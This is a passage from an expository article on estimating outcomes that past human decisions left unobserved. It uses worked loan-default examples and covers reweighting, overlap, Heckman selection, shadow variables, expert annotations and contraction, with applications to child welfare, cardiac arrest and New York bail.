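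Outcome modelling and the doubly robust estimator also give 130. Both component models can fit this record perfectly, since 6 and 20 percent are the true default rates among the borrowers and 80 and 20 percent are the true approval rates. The doubly robust estimator protects against a badly fitted model but not against bias from unrecorded information.

The lender cannot tell from its record whether selection on recorded information holds, so it cannot tell whether to believe the 13 percent. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) explains that checking the assumption would require the missing data. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes an exception. When at least two variables have missing values, data can refute some versions of the assumption, though never confirm them. This doesn't help the lender, because its record has missing values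 in only one variable, default.

The lender therefore has to argue from how the officer made decisions. If the officer interviews every applicant and keeps no notes, the lender has a strong reason to reject the assumption. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* similarly describes the assumption as hard to justify, because the clinicians may have relied on bedside signs that are not in the data. The study applies the standard accuracy measures only to patients whose outcome is certain.

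### What the correction costs in precision

Even in version A, the 500 loans tell the lender less than 500 loans to randomly chosen applicants would. One thin-file borrower who happens to default adds five defaults to the estimate. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, where w is a case's weight:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 400 × 1.25² + 100 × 5² = 3,125, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 3,125 = 320. The 500 loans provide roughly as much information as 320 randomly chosen loans would. This rule of thumb assumes that all outcomes are equally variable.

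The loss of information grows quickly as approvals of thin files become rarer. If the officer had approved 490 strong files and only 10 thin ones, each thin-file borrower would represent 50 applicants, and the 500 loans would provide about as much information as 39 equally weighted loans.

A better formula cannot avoid this imprecision without further assumptions. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) discusses a lower limit on the variance of a broad class of estimators that assume nothing about the shape of the relationship between facts and outcomes. In this limit, the variance of the outcome for each kind of case is divided by the probability of the decision that reveals the outcome. For version A, this gives 0.09 / 0.8 ≈ 0.11 for strong files and 0.24 / 0.2 = 1.2 for thin ones, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from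 the group the officer seldom lent to. More precision requires more thin-file loans or an assumption that links thin files to strong ones.

### Why a fixed cut-off is hard to correct for

If an approval probability is zero, the weight becomes 1/0, which is undefined, so the method fails. If the lender had approved all strong files and no thin ones from the start, the record would contain 50 defaults among 500 strong files and no outcomes for thin ones. The default rate of all applicants could then be anywhere from 5 percent, if no thin-file applicant would default, to 55 percent, if all of them would.

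Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call this failure deterministic and distinguish it from a stochastic one. In a deterministic failure, some people cannot receive the decision. In a stochastic failure, they could have received it, but by chance nobody like them in the sample did. Collecting more data solves the stochastic problem but not the deterministic one.

Sometimes the missing average doesn't matter. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that it may not be meaningful to ask about a person's outcome under one decision when they are certain to receive the other. For instance, if the law bars a bank from lending to children, the bank does not need their default rate. But thin-file applicants are often people a lender is considering lending to.

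When an algorithm makes the decisions, an institution can store the rule and every input, so selection depends only on recorded information. But many algorithms apply a fixed cut-off, so two applicants with the same inputs always get the same answer and there is no overlap. Human decision makers are inconsistent, which creates overlap. The officer in version A, for example, lent to some thin-file applicants and not to others. However, what looks like inconsistency may be a response to unrecorded information, as in version B.

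Collecting more facts about each case involves a similar trade-off, as D'Amour and colleagues show. It makes relevant information less likely to be missing, but it also makes past decisions easier to predict, which pushes approval probabilities towards zero or one. If every kind of case has at least a chance η of each decision, no method can predict more than a share 1 − η of the decisions correctly. In the loan example η is 0.2, and the best guess ("approve strong files, refuse thin ones") is right for exactly 80 percent of applicants. An analyst can therefore check for extreme probabilities by measuring how accurately a model predicts past decisions. If it is 97 percent accurate, some people had at most a 3 percent chance of one of the two decisions.

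They also show that when many recorded facts are largely unrelated to one another, the overlap condition fails unless the approved and refused groups have nearly the same average on most of them. Few institutions choose people that evenly. The condition is easier to meet if the decision depended on only a few of the recorded facts.

Rafieian, in *A Matrix Completion Solution to the Problem of Ignoring the Ignorability Assumption*, studies what standard methods estimate when an algorithm's decisions are partly deterministic. The setting is a digital platform that wants to know the average effect of an intervention, such as a discount. Some users are certain to receive it, some are certain not to, and for the rest chance plays a part. The average effect over everyone is

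τ = α₁τ₁ + α₀τ₀ + αᵣτᵣ

where the α's are the shares of the three groups and the τ's are the effects in them. The data can reveal only τᵣ, the effect among users for whom chance played a part. An estimate of τᵣ misses the overall average by α₀(τ₀ − τᵣ) + α₁(τ₁ − τᵣ), which can be any size because nothing in the data limits τ₀ or τ₁.

In one simulation with 100,000 cases, a quarter of users never got the intervention (true effect 1), a quarter always did (true effect 8), and half got it with some probability (true effect 2), so the true average effect was 3.25. Rafieian tried inverse-probability weighting and double machine learning, a method that predicts both the outcome and the decision from the recorded facts and then relates the errors in the two predictions.

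| What the analyst knows about the algorithm | Double machine learning | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| The exact probabilities | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| All of its inputs, but not the probabilities | 3.64 or 1.59, depending on the model | 2.39 |
| Some of its inputs | 4.54 or 4.22, depending on the model | 4.24 |

With the exact probabilities, both methods recover the effect of 2 in the middle group, but this answers a narrower question because it covers only that group. In the other rows, the estimates match neither 2 nor 3.25. The methods drop users with a probability of exactly zero or one, but a fitted model gives those users values such as 0.01 or 0.99, so they can remain in the calculation and distort it. The weighting estimates in the lower rows already exclude everyone with a fitted probability below 0.05 or above 0.95. Institutions could avoid much of this problem by storing the probability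 with which their algorithm made each decision.

The gap between the groups is unlikely to be small in practice. A ride-hailing company gives discounts to the customers it expects to respond most and withholds them from those it expects to respond least, so the groups without overlap come from the two extremes. Rafieian's remedy estimates the missing effects from the same users' responses to other interventions, and assumes that a few underlying patterns explain all the responses. A platform that runs dozens of promotions might have suitable data, but a court doesn't if it decides only once whether to release a defendant.

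Lending is simpler in one way because the only outcome that matters is the one observed after approval, so approval probabilities of zero cause problems but probabilities of one do not. It is harder in another way because a lender has no outcomes below its cut-off. When people on both sides of a cut-off have outcomes, an analyst can compare those just above it with those just below, who are nearly alike. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) extends this idea to a wide class of known algorithms, including deterministic ones. A lender can only extrapolate from above the cut-off. An outcome model does this without any warning, and it will produce a default rate for applicants with thin credit files even if its training data included none. Liu and colleagues describe methods that make the extrapolation explicit by assuming that outcomes change only gradually as the recorded facts change. This assumption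 is less believable the further an applicant fell below the cut-off.

### Testing a risk score for child-welfare calls

Coston and colleagues applied the doubly robust method to the child-welfare decisions described earlier, where the outcome is whether someone reports the family again if the agency does *not* investigate. They used over 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data included more than 1,000 facts about each call, including the type of allegation, the call worker's ratings of risk and danger, and county records on everyone involved, such as criminal justice and behavioural health records.

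They trained a standard model on the recorded outcomes of all calls and a "counterfactual" model only on calls without an investigation, so the second model estimated the risk if the agency doesn't investigate. They compared the two models in three ways. One of these, the doubly robust test, estimated the outcome without an investigation for every call, giving each uninvestigated family a weight of 1 / (1 − the chance of an investigation).

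| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | The standard model looks better, and the counterfactual model seems to overstate risk |
| Recorded outcomes of uninvestigated calls only | The two models look equally good |
| Doubly robust estimate for all calls | The counterfactual model ranks families better and its probabilities fit, while the standard model understates risk |

An agency's choice of model would have depended on the test it used. The standard model looks better when tested on recorded outcomes because investigations had helped some of the families. Testing on uninvestigated calls leaves out the investigated families, for whom the standard model does worst.

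The true outcomes without an investigation are unknown, so the doubly robust result could be wrong. Its outcome component is the counterfactual model, which is one of the two models being tested. If the estimated chances of an investigation were badly off, the test would partly compare that model's predictions with themselves.

Evidence from outside the test makes this less worrying. After an investigation, social workers decide whether to offer a family services and whether to place a child in care. If they judge risk competently, families whose children were placed should have the highest scores and uninvestigated families the lowest. The counterfactual model's scores followed this order, but the standard model gave high scores to uninvestigated families more often than to any other group. The agency investigated about half of all calls. If it had used the standard model's scores to choose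 the same share, it would have missed nearly 50 percent of the cases that ended in a placement, compared with 27 percent under the counterfactual model. In predicting placement, the standard model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62.

These checks depend on the social workers' judgement, and an AUC of 0.62 is modest. They support the ranking of the two models, but they are weaker evidence that the counterfactual model's probabilities are right, which still depends on the call workers having used almost no information outside the record. With more than 1,000 facts per call, overlap is also a concern, unless only a few of those facts influenced the decisions.

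Coston and colleagues also weighted the data on which they trained the counterfactual model, but its performance did not improve. They attribute this to having plenty of data and a flexible type of model, which can learn each group's risk without weights, as in version A. Weighting matters more for testing, and for training a model too simple to fit every group.

### Places with no recorded outcomes

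A hospital that is considering buying a prediction model often has no outcomes of its own to test it on. *Beyond the Training Distribution* extends the doubly robust method to this situation. The analyst has a source population with selectively observed outcomes and a target population with recorded facts only. The extension also assumes that people with the same recorded facts have the same risk in both populations, and that no kind of person is vastly more common in the target than in the source.

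Each observed case in the source then gets two weights multiplied together:

weight = (share of x in the target / share of x in the source) × 1 / π(x)

Suppose version A's lender plans to open a branch in a town where 20 percent of applicants have strong files and 80 percent have thin ones. Each strong-file borrower now has a weight of (0.2 / 0.5) × 1.25 = 0.5, and each thin-file borrower has a weight of (0.8 / 0.5) × 5 = 8. The weighted total is 40 × 0.5 + 40 × 8 = 340 defaults per 1,000 applicants, or 34 percent. The effective sample size falls from 320 to about 154, because most applicants in the new town have thin files, and the lender has the least data on that group.

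The study applied the method to records from American intensive-care units. It trained models at one hospital to predict four abnormal laboratory results, such as signs of heart strain or low blood oxygen, which are known only if a clinician ordered the test. It then estimated the models' errors at three other hospitals with different mixes of patients. For heart strain at two of the hospitals and low oxygen at one, correcting only for selective testing gave a significantly lower error than also correcting for the patient mix. For other combinations of outcome and hospital, the methods gave similar results.

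Nobody knows the true errors at those hospitals, because the untested patients there have no result either. When the researchers simulated a hidden factor that influenced both testing and the outcome, every estimator they tried, including their own, became more biased as the factor grew stronger.

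## What can be done when decision makers used unrecorded information?

In version B of the loan example, reweighting gives a default rate of 13 percent instead of the true 25, because the officer's interviews went unrecorded. A better formula cannot correct this error. Suppose lenders in two towns hold identical records, with the same 1,000 files, 500 approvals and 44 defaults. In the first town, every refused applicant would have repaid, and in the second, all would have defaulted. The true default rates are 4.4 and 54.4 percent. Any calculation from the records gives the same answer for both towns, so it must be wrong for at least one.

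*Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information* (2019) calls situations observationally equivalent when more records of the same kind would not tell them apart. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, conclude that only information about the unseen cases can help, and that it must come from a different kind of data or from an assumption. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible answers, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

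Filling in missing outcomes with machine predictions doesn't avoid the problem. A popular method, prediction-powered inference, uses a model trained elsewhere to predict everyone's outcome, then corrects the average prediction by the model's mean error on the cases with known outcomes. Suppose a lender in version B obtains a perfect outside model, which predicts a default rate of 10 percent for strong files and 40 percent for thin ones. Its average prediction of 25 percent is correct. Among the borrowers, however, it predicts 16 percent and only 8.8 percent defaulted, so the correction subtracts 7.2 points and lowers the estimate to 17.8 percent. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested several variants on housing prices and found all of them biased when the chance of seeing a price depended on the price itself.

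### Heckman's selection model

Heckman's model adds an assumption about how the unrecorded reasons for approval relate to the unrecorded causes of the outcome. It has two equations:

approved if g(w) + u > 0

outcome = f(x) + ε, seen only if approved

Here w stands for the recorded facts that influence approval and x for those that predict the outcome. The term u combines the unrecorded factors that favoured approval, and ε combines those that raise the outcome. The model assumes that u and ε follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, selection depended only on recorded information. Otherwise, whether an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself, as *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) explains.

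The average outcome among approved cases is then

f(x) + ρσλ(g(w)), with λ(z) = φ(z) / Φ(z)

where σ is the standard deviation of ε, φ is the normal density and Φ the normal cumulative probability. The term λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the average of u among approved applicants with the same recorded facts. It is 0.35 for people who had an 80 percent chance of approval and 1.40 for people who had a 20 percent chance. Someone approved against the odds usually had something unrecorded in their favour.

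In Heckman's two-step procedure, the analyst first fits a probit regression of approval on w, using all applicants, and computes λ for each. The analyst then regresses the outcomes of the approved applicants on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. Dropping the λ term from the fitted equation gives a prediction for every applicant, approved or not.

Because default is a yes-or-no outcome, credit researchers often use a variant called the bivariate probit, in which a person defaults if f(x) + ε is above zero. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes it as theoretically sound for lending but limited by its linear equations. In version B, it runs into trouble at once. The lender has two default rates, 6 percent for approved strong files and 20 percent for approved thin ones, and must determine three unknowns: the default rate of all strong-file applicants, that of all thin-file applicants,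 and ρ. Any moderate value of ρ will do:

| Assumed correlation ρ | Strong files | Thin files | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 20% | 13% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 32% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 10% | 48% | 29% |
| True rates | 10% | 40% | 25% |

The first three rows all reproduce the lender's approvals and defaults exactly. The correlation is negative when the officer is good at spotting future defaulters.

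An *excluded variable*, or instrument, can make it possible to determine ρ. It affects approval but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose the branch has more money to lend in some months than in others, and the month has nothing else to do with who defaults. Each of the two types of file then has two default rates among borrowers, one for months with less money and one for months with more, which gives four rates for three unknowns. If the default rate rises when the officer approves more people, the extra borrowers were worse risks, and the size of the rise determines ρ.

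Even with an excluded variable, the model would not be exactly right here, because it allows only one value of ρ. To reproduce the true default rates, ρ would have to be about −0.51 among strong files and −0.38 among thin ones. The model also assumes a normal distribution, which neither the loan example nor real loan officers' decisions follow.

When the recorded facts vary continuously, as income does, the model often returns an estimate even without an excluded variable. That estimate depends on the slight curve in λ, which comes from the assumed normal distribution. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) warns that if both equations use the same facts, the correction term can become nearly a copy of those facts, and the regression then can't separate them. *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) replaces the normal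 distribution with one that allows more extreme values, but the analyst still has to assume a shape. *Full-semiparametric-likelihood-based inference for non-ignorable missing data* (2019) points out that some models remain unidentified even when the analyst has specified the form of both equations.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) measured how much the excluded variable matters. Howe simulated 2,000 cases at a time, hid about half of the outcomes, and set the true correlation to 0.9. Neural networks predicted outcomes in the region where at most 30 percent of cases had a visible outcome. The unrecorded part of the outcome had a standard deviation of 0.5 in that region. The table gives the networks' average error there and the share of outcomes that fell inside intervals meant to contain 90 percent of them.

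| Method | Bias | Share inside the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.441 | 64.4% |
| Weighting with the true selection probabilities | 0.678 | 43.1% |
| Heckman's two steps, with an excluded variable | 0.002 | 88.9% |
| Heckman's two steps, without one | 0.778 | 40.3% |
| Both equations fitted together, without one | 0.582 | 84.7% |

Weighting did worse than no correction because it gave the most influence to cases selected despite a low probability of selection, and these had the largest unrecorded advantages. The intervals in the last row are misleading. They look nearly right only because the individual networks' results differed so much that the intervals became very wide. The estimated correlation was 0.14 instead of 0.9.

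These figures favor Heckman's method because Howe drew the errors from the normal distribution it assumes. Howe also fitted the model to published AI benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report and no excluded variable was available. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1, a common sign that the data don't determine it. Credit researchers have nonetheless used the model for decades. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) lists applications to refused borrowers going back to 2001. Before trusting one of them, I would want to know what its excluded variable was and why it was unrelated to default.

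### Shadow variables

A *shadow variable*, the reverse of an excluded variable, predicts the outcome but is unrelated to approval among people with the same outcome and the same other recorded facts. The lender must know its value for all applicants, including those who were refused.

Suppose version B's lender later buys data on missed phone bills, which the officer never saw. Take the 500 thin-file applicants, and suppose 60 percent of those who would default have missed bills, compared with 20 percent of those who would repay. The lender sees the following:

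| | All applicants | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bills | 180 | 16 | 12 |
| No missed bills | 320 | 64 | 8 |

Let each approved repayer stand for r applicants and each approved defaulter for d applicants. If phone bills played no part in approval once the outcome is given, r and d are the same in both rows:

16r + 12d = 180

64r + 8d = 320

The solution is r = 3.75 and d = 10, so the 20 observed defaulters represent 200 applicants, which is the true number. Under ordinary weighting, each had a weight of 5, so the estimate was only 100. The lender could therefore work out how strongly the interviews had favoured good risks without knowing what happened in them.

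If the trait barely predicts default, the two equations become almost multiples of each other, and a few chance defaults can change the answer greatly. The answer can also be wrong if the trait was connected with approval. If 6 of the 16 repayers with missed bills had been refused and their loans had gone to 6 repayers without missed bills, the same calculation would give 247 defaults. Such a connection can exist even though the officer never saw the bills, because people who miss bills may also tend to seem evasive in interviews, even among those who would repay.

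*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a 2013 study by Bücker and colleagues of 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. The original study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because this was the trait least connected with acceptance, but nobody had checked whether it predicted default. It scored 0.33 on a measure of this, where a useless trait scores about 1 on average and analysts usually want at least 10.

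Bücker tested all 13 traits that the bank had recorded but found none that predicted default strongly enough without being connected to acceptance. Four showed no clear connection with acceptance, but none of these scored above 3.0 as a predictor of default. Only the credit bureau score passed the threshold for predicting default, at 16.8, and it was among the traits most closely tied to acceptance.

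The result was therefore almost uninformative. The original estimate was that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for someone who would repay than for someone with the same recorded facts who would default. Bücker's recalculated range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000 and has no proven confidence level. The model's weights were so uneven that the 4,000 accepted applications carried about as much information as 154 equally weighted ones.

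A much larger data set didn't help. Lending Club, an American online lender, received 1,839,397 applications in 2014 and funded 223,102 of them. All six traits that Bücker could test were connected with acceptance. The credit score influenced the decision about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

Bücker proves that this is to be expected when a bank builds the best score it can for predicting default and approves people according to that score plus unrelated chance. A trait can then affect approval only through the score. If the trait improves the prediction, the best score uses it, so the chance of approval changes with the trait and the trait can't be a shadow variable.

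The proof has exceptions. The bank's formula may be too simple to use a trait in the form that matters. A scorecard that only adds up points cannot represent a trait that is risky at both very low and very high values, so the square of such a trait might qualify. An analyst might also study a different outcome from the bank's, such as default within five years instead of one, or a different population from the one the bank used to build its score. But in Bücker's simulations, a trait became useful only when the scorecard could express none of its influence on default. Finding such a trait requires knowing how default depends on it among all applicants, which is close to what the analyst was trying to learn. Human decision makers optimise less thoroughly, so they may well overlook a useful trait, but their impressions can still be correlated with it.

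### Proxy outcomes

A lender can sometimes find out from a credit bureau whether the people it refused later defaulted on somebody else's loan. These are real data on the missing group. Using them as a substitute requires that, among refused applicants with the same recorded facts,

P(default elsewhere | borrowed elsewhere) = P(would have defaulted here)

But the other lender also chose its borrowers, so a milder form of the selection problem remains. Of the 400 thin-file applicants whom version B's officer refused, 180, or 45 percent, would have defaulted. If the other lender also interviews them and lends to 100, of whom 30 default, applying that 30 percent rate to all 400 gives 120 defaults. Adding the 20 defaults among the officer's own borrowers gives 140 for all thin files. That is closer to the true 200 than the 100 obtained by weighting, but still far too low. A lender that charges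 higher interest could cause an error in the opposite direction, since the interest may push people into default.

Decisions that an agency quickly reverses can provide another kind of proxy. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding*, Kiani, Barton and colleagues (2023) wanted to predict what happens to children who stay with their families after a report of maltreatment. Agencies record less about these children than about those they remove from home, so the researchers used children who went back to their families within 30 days of removal. Agencies had collected the fuller information on this group, and the researchers could observe whether the children were later safe at home.

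This works if the child was returned because the removal was a mistake, not because a danger had passed. The short stay must also have had little effect on what happened next, or the analyst must be able to adjust for that effect. Kiani and colleagues propose doing so by comparing places with strict and lenient removal policies. The fuller files must also contain everything that influenced both the return and the child's later safety. If a social worker sent a child home because of an unrecorded impression of the parents, the decision to return the child has the same problem of unrecorded information as the decision to remove them.

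A proxy can also measure the wrong thing, as re-arrests do. Hotline risk models often predict whether a child will end up in foster care. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out that many children at risk need help other than removal from their homes, and that an agency guided by this proxy could overlook these children.

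### Treating consistent decisions as outcomes

If every experienced call worker would dismiss a certain kind of call, they may be right to do so. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) base a method on this idea in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. The analyst first uses the recorded facts to estimate the chance that a human would make the decision that reveals the outcome. If that chance is below a small threshold, such as 5 percent, the analyst fills in the outcome that the humans evidently expected. For example, the analyst treats a call that workers would almost never investigate as one that would not have led to foster care, and a loan application that officers would almost never approve as a default. The analyst then trains the model on both the filled-in and the observed outcomes.

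They tried this on child-maltreatment calls in Allegheny County from 2010 to 2014, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children, with more than 800 recorded facts per referral. On the real data, overall accuracy hardly changed, because few calls were so clear that workers would nearly always dismiss them. The method helped considerably when the researchers altered the data so that workers confidently dismissed many more calls, but the researchers had also made those dismissals correct by design.

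The method repairs missing overlap by filling in regions where there are no outcomes to learn from. Its inventors say that it doesn't solve the problem of unrecorded information. It would do nothing in version B, because the officer approved 20 percent of thin files, well above the threshold. If a lender raised the threshold enough to include thin files, it would count all 400 refused thin-file applicants as defaulters and get 420 defaults among 500 people, more than twice the true number.

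Decision makers may also be consistent for reasons other than knowledge. In New Hampshire, defendants charged with murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges all detain them, they are following the law, so we learn little from their agreement about whether a particular defendant would have returned to court. Decision makers can also share a prejudice. The 2021 paper refines the method by checking that an apparent consensus comes from several workers rather than one or two. The refined method improved precision for high-risk calls that the usual foster-care label misses. The paper, too, states that the observed data cannot show whether a consensus is correct.

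### Asking experts what would have happened

Many patients arrive at hospital in a coma after a cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery, families often agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody finds out whether they would have woken up. Most earlier research counted these deaths as poor outcomes.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked specialists instead. They studied 2,391 patients treated at one American hospital between 2010 and 2022. For 1,431 of them, the outcome under continued treatment was unknown because doctors had withdrawn life support or the patient had died of organ failure or another arrest. Groups of three or four experts met by video to review the cases. They saw each patient's history, brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask for more details from the hospital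 record. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They answered on a seven-step scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

In all, 38 experts spent 1,032 hours on the task and gave 4,381 estimates.

| Experts' view of the chance of recovery | Patients |
|---|---|
| All put it below 1% | 518 (36%) |
| Some put it below 1%, others at 1% or more | 686 (48%) |
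| All put it at 1% or more | 227 (16%) |

In 86 percent of cases, every expert put the patient's chance of doing well below 10 percent. So the traditional assumption that all these patients would have done badly may be roughly right on average but wrong for a minority, for whom the error matters a great deal.

The reviewers may share the error of the doctors who made the original decisions. They too have seen patients with certain signs nearly always die, often because someone had withdrawn treatment after seeing those signs. The belief that such patients will die can therefore be self-fulfilling for decades. The reviewers also knew that the patients had died. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Specialists from the hospital that had treated the patients gave somewhat lower estimates than outsiders, which might reflect shared local pessimism or better knowledge of the setting.

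Two checks offer limited reassurance. When experts judged 34 cases again at least a year later, their typical answer did not change, but a shared mistake can be just as stable. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, who rated all of them as having at least a good chance of recovery. However, the experts had information on these patients up to discharge, which made the task much easier. The study did not include the most important check, which would be on patients who looked hopeless but continued to receive treatment.

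*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* used these estimates to train prediction models on nearly the same patients, 1,068 with a known outcome and 1,429 without. It converted each expert's answer into a probability and averaged these for each patient. It trained the models to predict the known outcomes and, for the other patients, to stay close to the experts' average. It varied how much emphasis training placed on matching the experts.

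| Emphasis on the experts | AUC, known outcomes | Average squared error, known outcomes | Average distance from the experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

All three models rank the patients with known outcomes equally well, so comparing their AUCs would not show how much their predicted probabilities differ. The model that ignores the experts gives probabilities that differ from theirs by 41 percentage points on average, mostly because its predictions are more optimistic. On the known outcomes, the model that follows the experts most closely has a squared error above 0.25, the error from predicting 50 percent for every patient. Part of the increase in error comes from the extra weight that the last two models also gave to patients with a known poor outcome.

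Unrecorded information probably explains much of the remaining conflict. The models used only nine early facts, such as age and the first heart rhythm, while the experts also saw the scans. Two patients can match on all nine facts and have very different scans, and doctors will more often withdraw treatment from the one with the worse scan. Patients whose treatment was withdrawn and those whose treatment continued can therefore have different chances of recovery, even when the model must give them the same prediction. For a new patient about whom nobody has yet decided, the model should predict the average of the two groups' recovery rates, weighted by group size, even if this fits neither group perfectly. The accuracy of that average depends on the experts' guesses.

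There are several ways to use those guesses, and the known outcomes are little help in choosing between them. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, compared ten ways of handling the missing outcomes, some based on past decisions and others on the expert panel. The resulting models performed about equally well on patients whose outcome was known. But for 19.6 percent of the test patients whose outcome was unknown, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10 percent. That difference could affect whether a family decides to continue treatment.

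## Can differences between decision makers replace an experiment?

To tell what the officer noticed in the interviews, Version B's lender needs to see how some of the refused applicants would have repaid. A more lenient colleague may already have lent to people like them. In many courts, banks and agencies, cases go to whoever is on duty. If a strict and a lenient judge hear similar defendants, researchers can use the lenient judge's releases to see what happens when the kind of defendant the strict judge would detain is released.

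Suppose version B's lender has a second, more lenient officer, and a lottery assigns 1,000 applicants to each officer. Each group has the mix described earlier, including 250 people who would default.

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong files approved (defaults) | 400 (24) | 480 (42) |
| Thin files approved (defaults) | 100 (20) | 420 (147) |
| All loans (defaults) | 500 (44) | 900 (189) |
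| Default rate | 8.8% | 21% |

The lottery makes the two groups of applicants comparable, but the approvals are not random because both officers choose borrowers using impressions they never write down.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduces *contraction*, a method that uses a lenient decision maker's cases to compare an algorithm with a strict decision maker. The method relies on past records, which can test a rule wherever the rule is stricter than the past decisions.

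1. Take all the cases of the most lenient decision maker, here 1,000 applications and 900 loans.
2. Rank the approved cases by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the approval rate matches the strict decision maker's. To get from 900 loans to 500, the lender removes 400 thin files, which leaves 480 strong files and 20 thin ones.
4. Count the failures among the remaining cases, which are all on record, and compare them with the strict decision maker's failures.

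The 480 strong files include 42 defaults, and 20 thin files with a 35 percent default rate add 7. The algorithm would have had 49 defaults on 500 loans, or 9.8 percent, compared with the strict officer's 8.8 percent. Based on the strict officer's record, the estimated default rate for the rule "approve all strong files" was 6 percent instead of the true 10, so contraction corrects the ranking and comes close to the true rate.

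The contraction estimate is slightly too low because the lenient officer also turned away 20 people with strong files, 8 of whom would have defaulted. Contraction tests the algorithm only on applicants the lenient officer approved, so the estimate includes the effect of that officer's screening. If the officer were an exceptional interviewer who refused only future defaulters (20 with strong files and 80 with thin ones), contraction would give about 36 defaults on 500 loans. The algorithm would then appear to do better than the strict officer, who had 44 defaults, although using the algorithm alone would still lead to 50.

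*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes contraction, which tests a decision rule on the people approved by the most lenient decision maker. Its abstract says this method is effective even when unrecorded information influenced the decisions. That is true only if the most lenient decision maker refuses few people or isn't much better than the others at using such information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a "heuristic", which seems fair. Contraction also can't test a rule that approves more people than the most lenient decision maker does.

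This method also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 applicants per officer, a gap of 5 defaults could easily be due to chance. The lender would need about 14,000 applicants per officer for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this idea to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of them before trial, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, because under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk of missing court. They trained a model on the released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record.

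The researchers grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week so that they could compare judges who had similar cases, then ranked the judges within each group by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the strictest fifth released about 61 percent.

Stricter judges do not start with the riskiest people whom lenient judges release, as they would if they only set a lower bar for detention. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have found all their extra detainees among the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. On average, the four stricter groups had a jail rate 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient group's and 18.7 percent fewer missed court dates. They could have achieved the same reduction by raising the jail rate only 6.3 points if they had jailed the people lenient judges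 released in order of predicted risk, riskiest first.

These results could reflect the lenient judges' skill instead of the algorithm's. To check, the researchers trained a model only on people whom the most lenient judges had released, then used it to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had been unusually good at spotting hidden risks, the predictions would have been too low, but they were about right for all four stricter groups.

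This check also gives evidence on whether New York's judges resemble version B's officer. In the loan example, applying the default rates of the lenient officer's borrowers to the strict officer's borrowers would predict 70 defaults. There were only 44, because the strict officer screened borrowers more carefully. New York's data show no such gap. Better screening by lenient judges could have cancelled out a gap, but only if it did so in each of the four groups. The check provides little evidence, however, about the 17 percent of defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

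The paper's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and also releases people whom judges had jailed. At the judges' release rate, defendants miss 24.7 percent fewer court dates. If the number of missed dates stays the same, the algorithm jails 42.0 percent fewer people. Judge assignment alone cannot support these figures, so the researchers also had to assume that judges selected defendants using only recorded information. They estimated jailed defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files.

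| Simulated policy | Fewer missed court dates | Assumption about unseen outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Jail 1 percentage point more defendants, choosing the riskiest of those released | Nearly 5% | None |
| Start from the lenient judges' releases and jail 13.0 points more by predicted risk | 32.9%, compared with 18.7% for the stricter judges | Judges hear similar cases, and lenient judges are no better at using unrecorded information |
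| Re-rank everyone at the same release rate | 24.7% | Jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files |
| Re-rank everyone, worst case | About 14% | Everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court |

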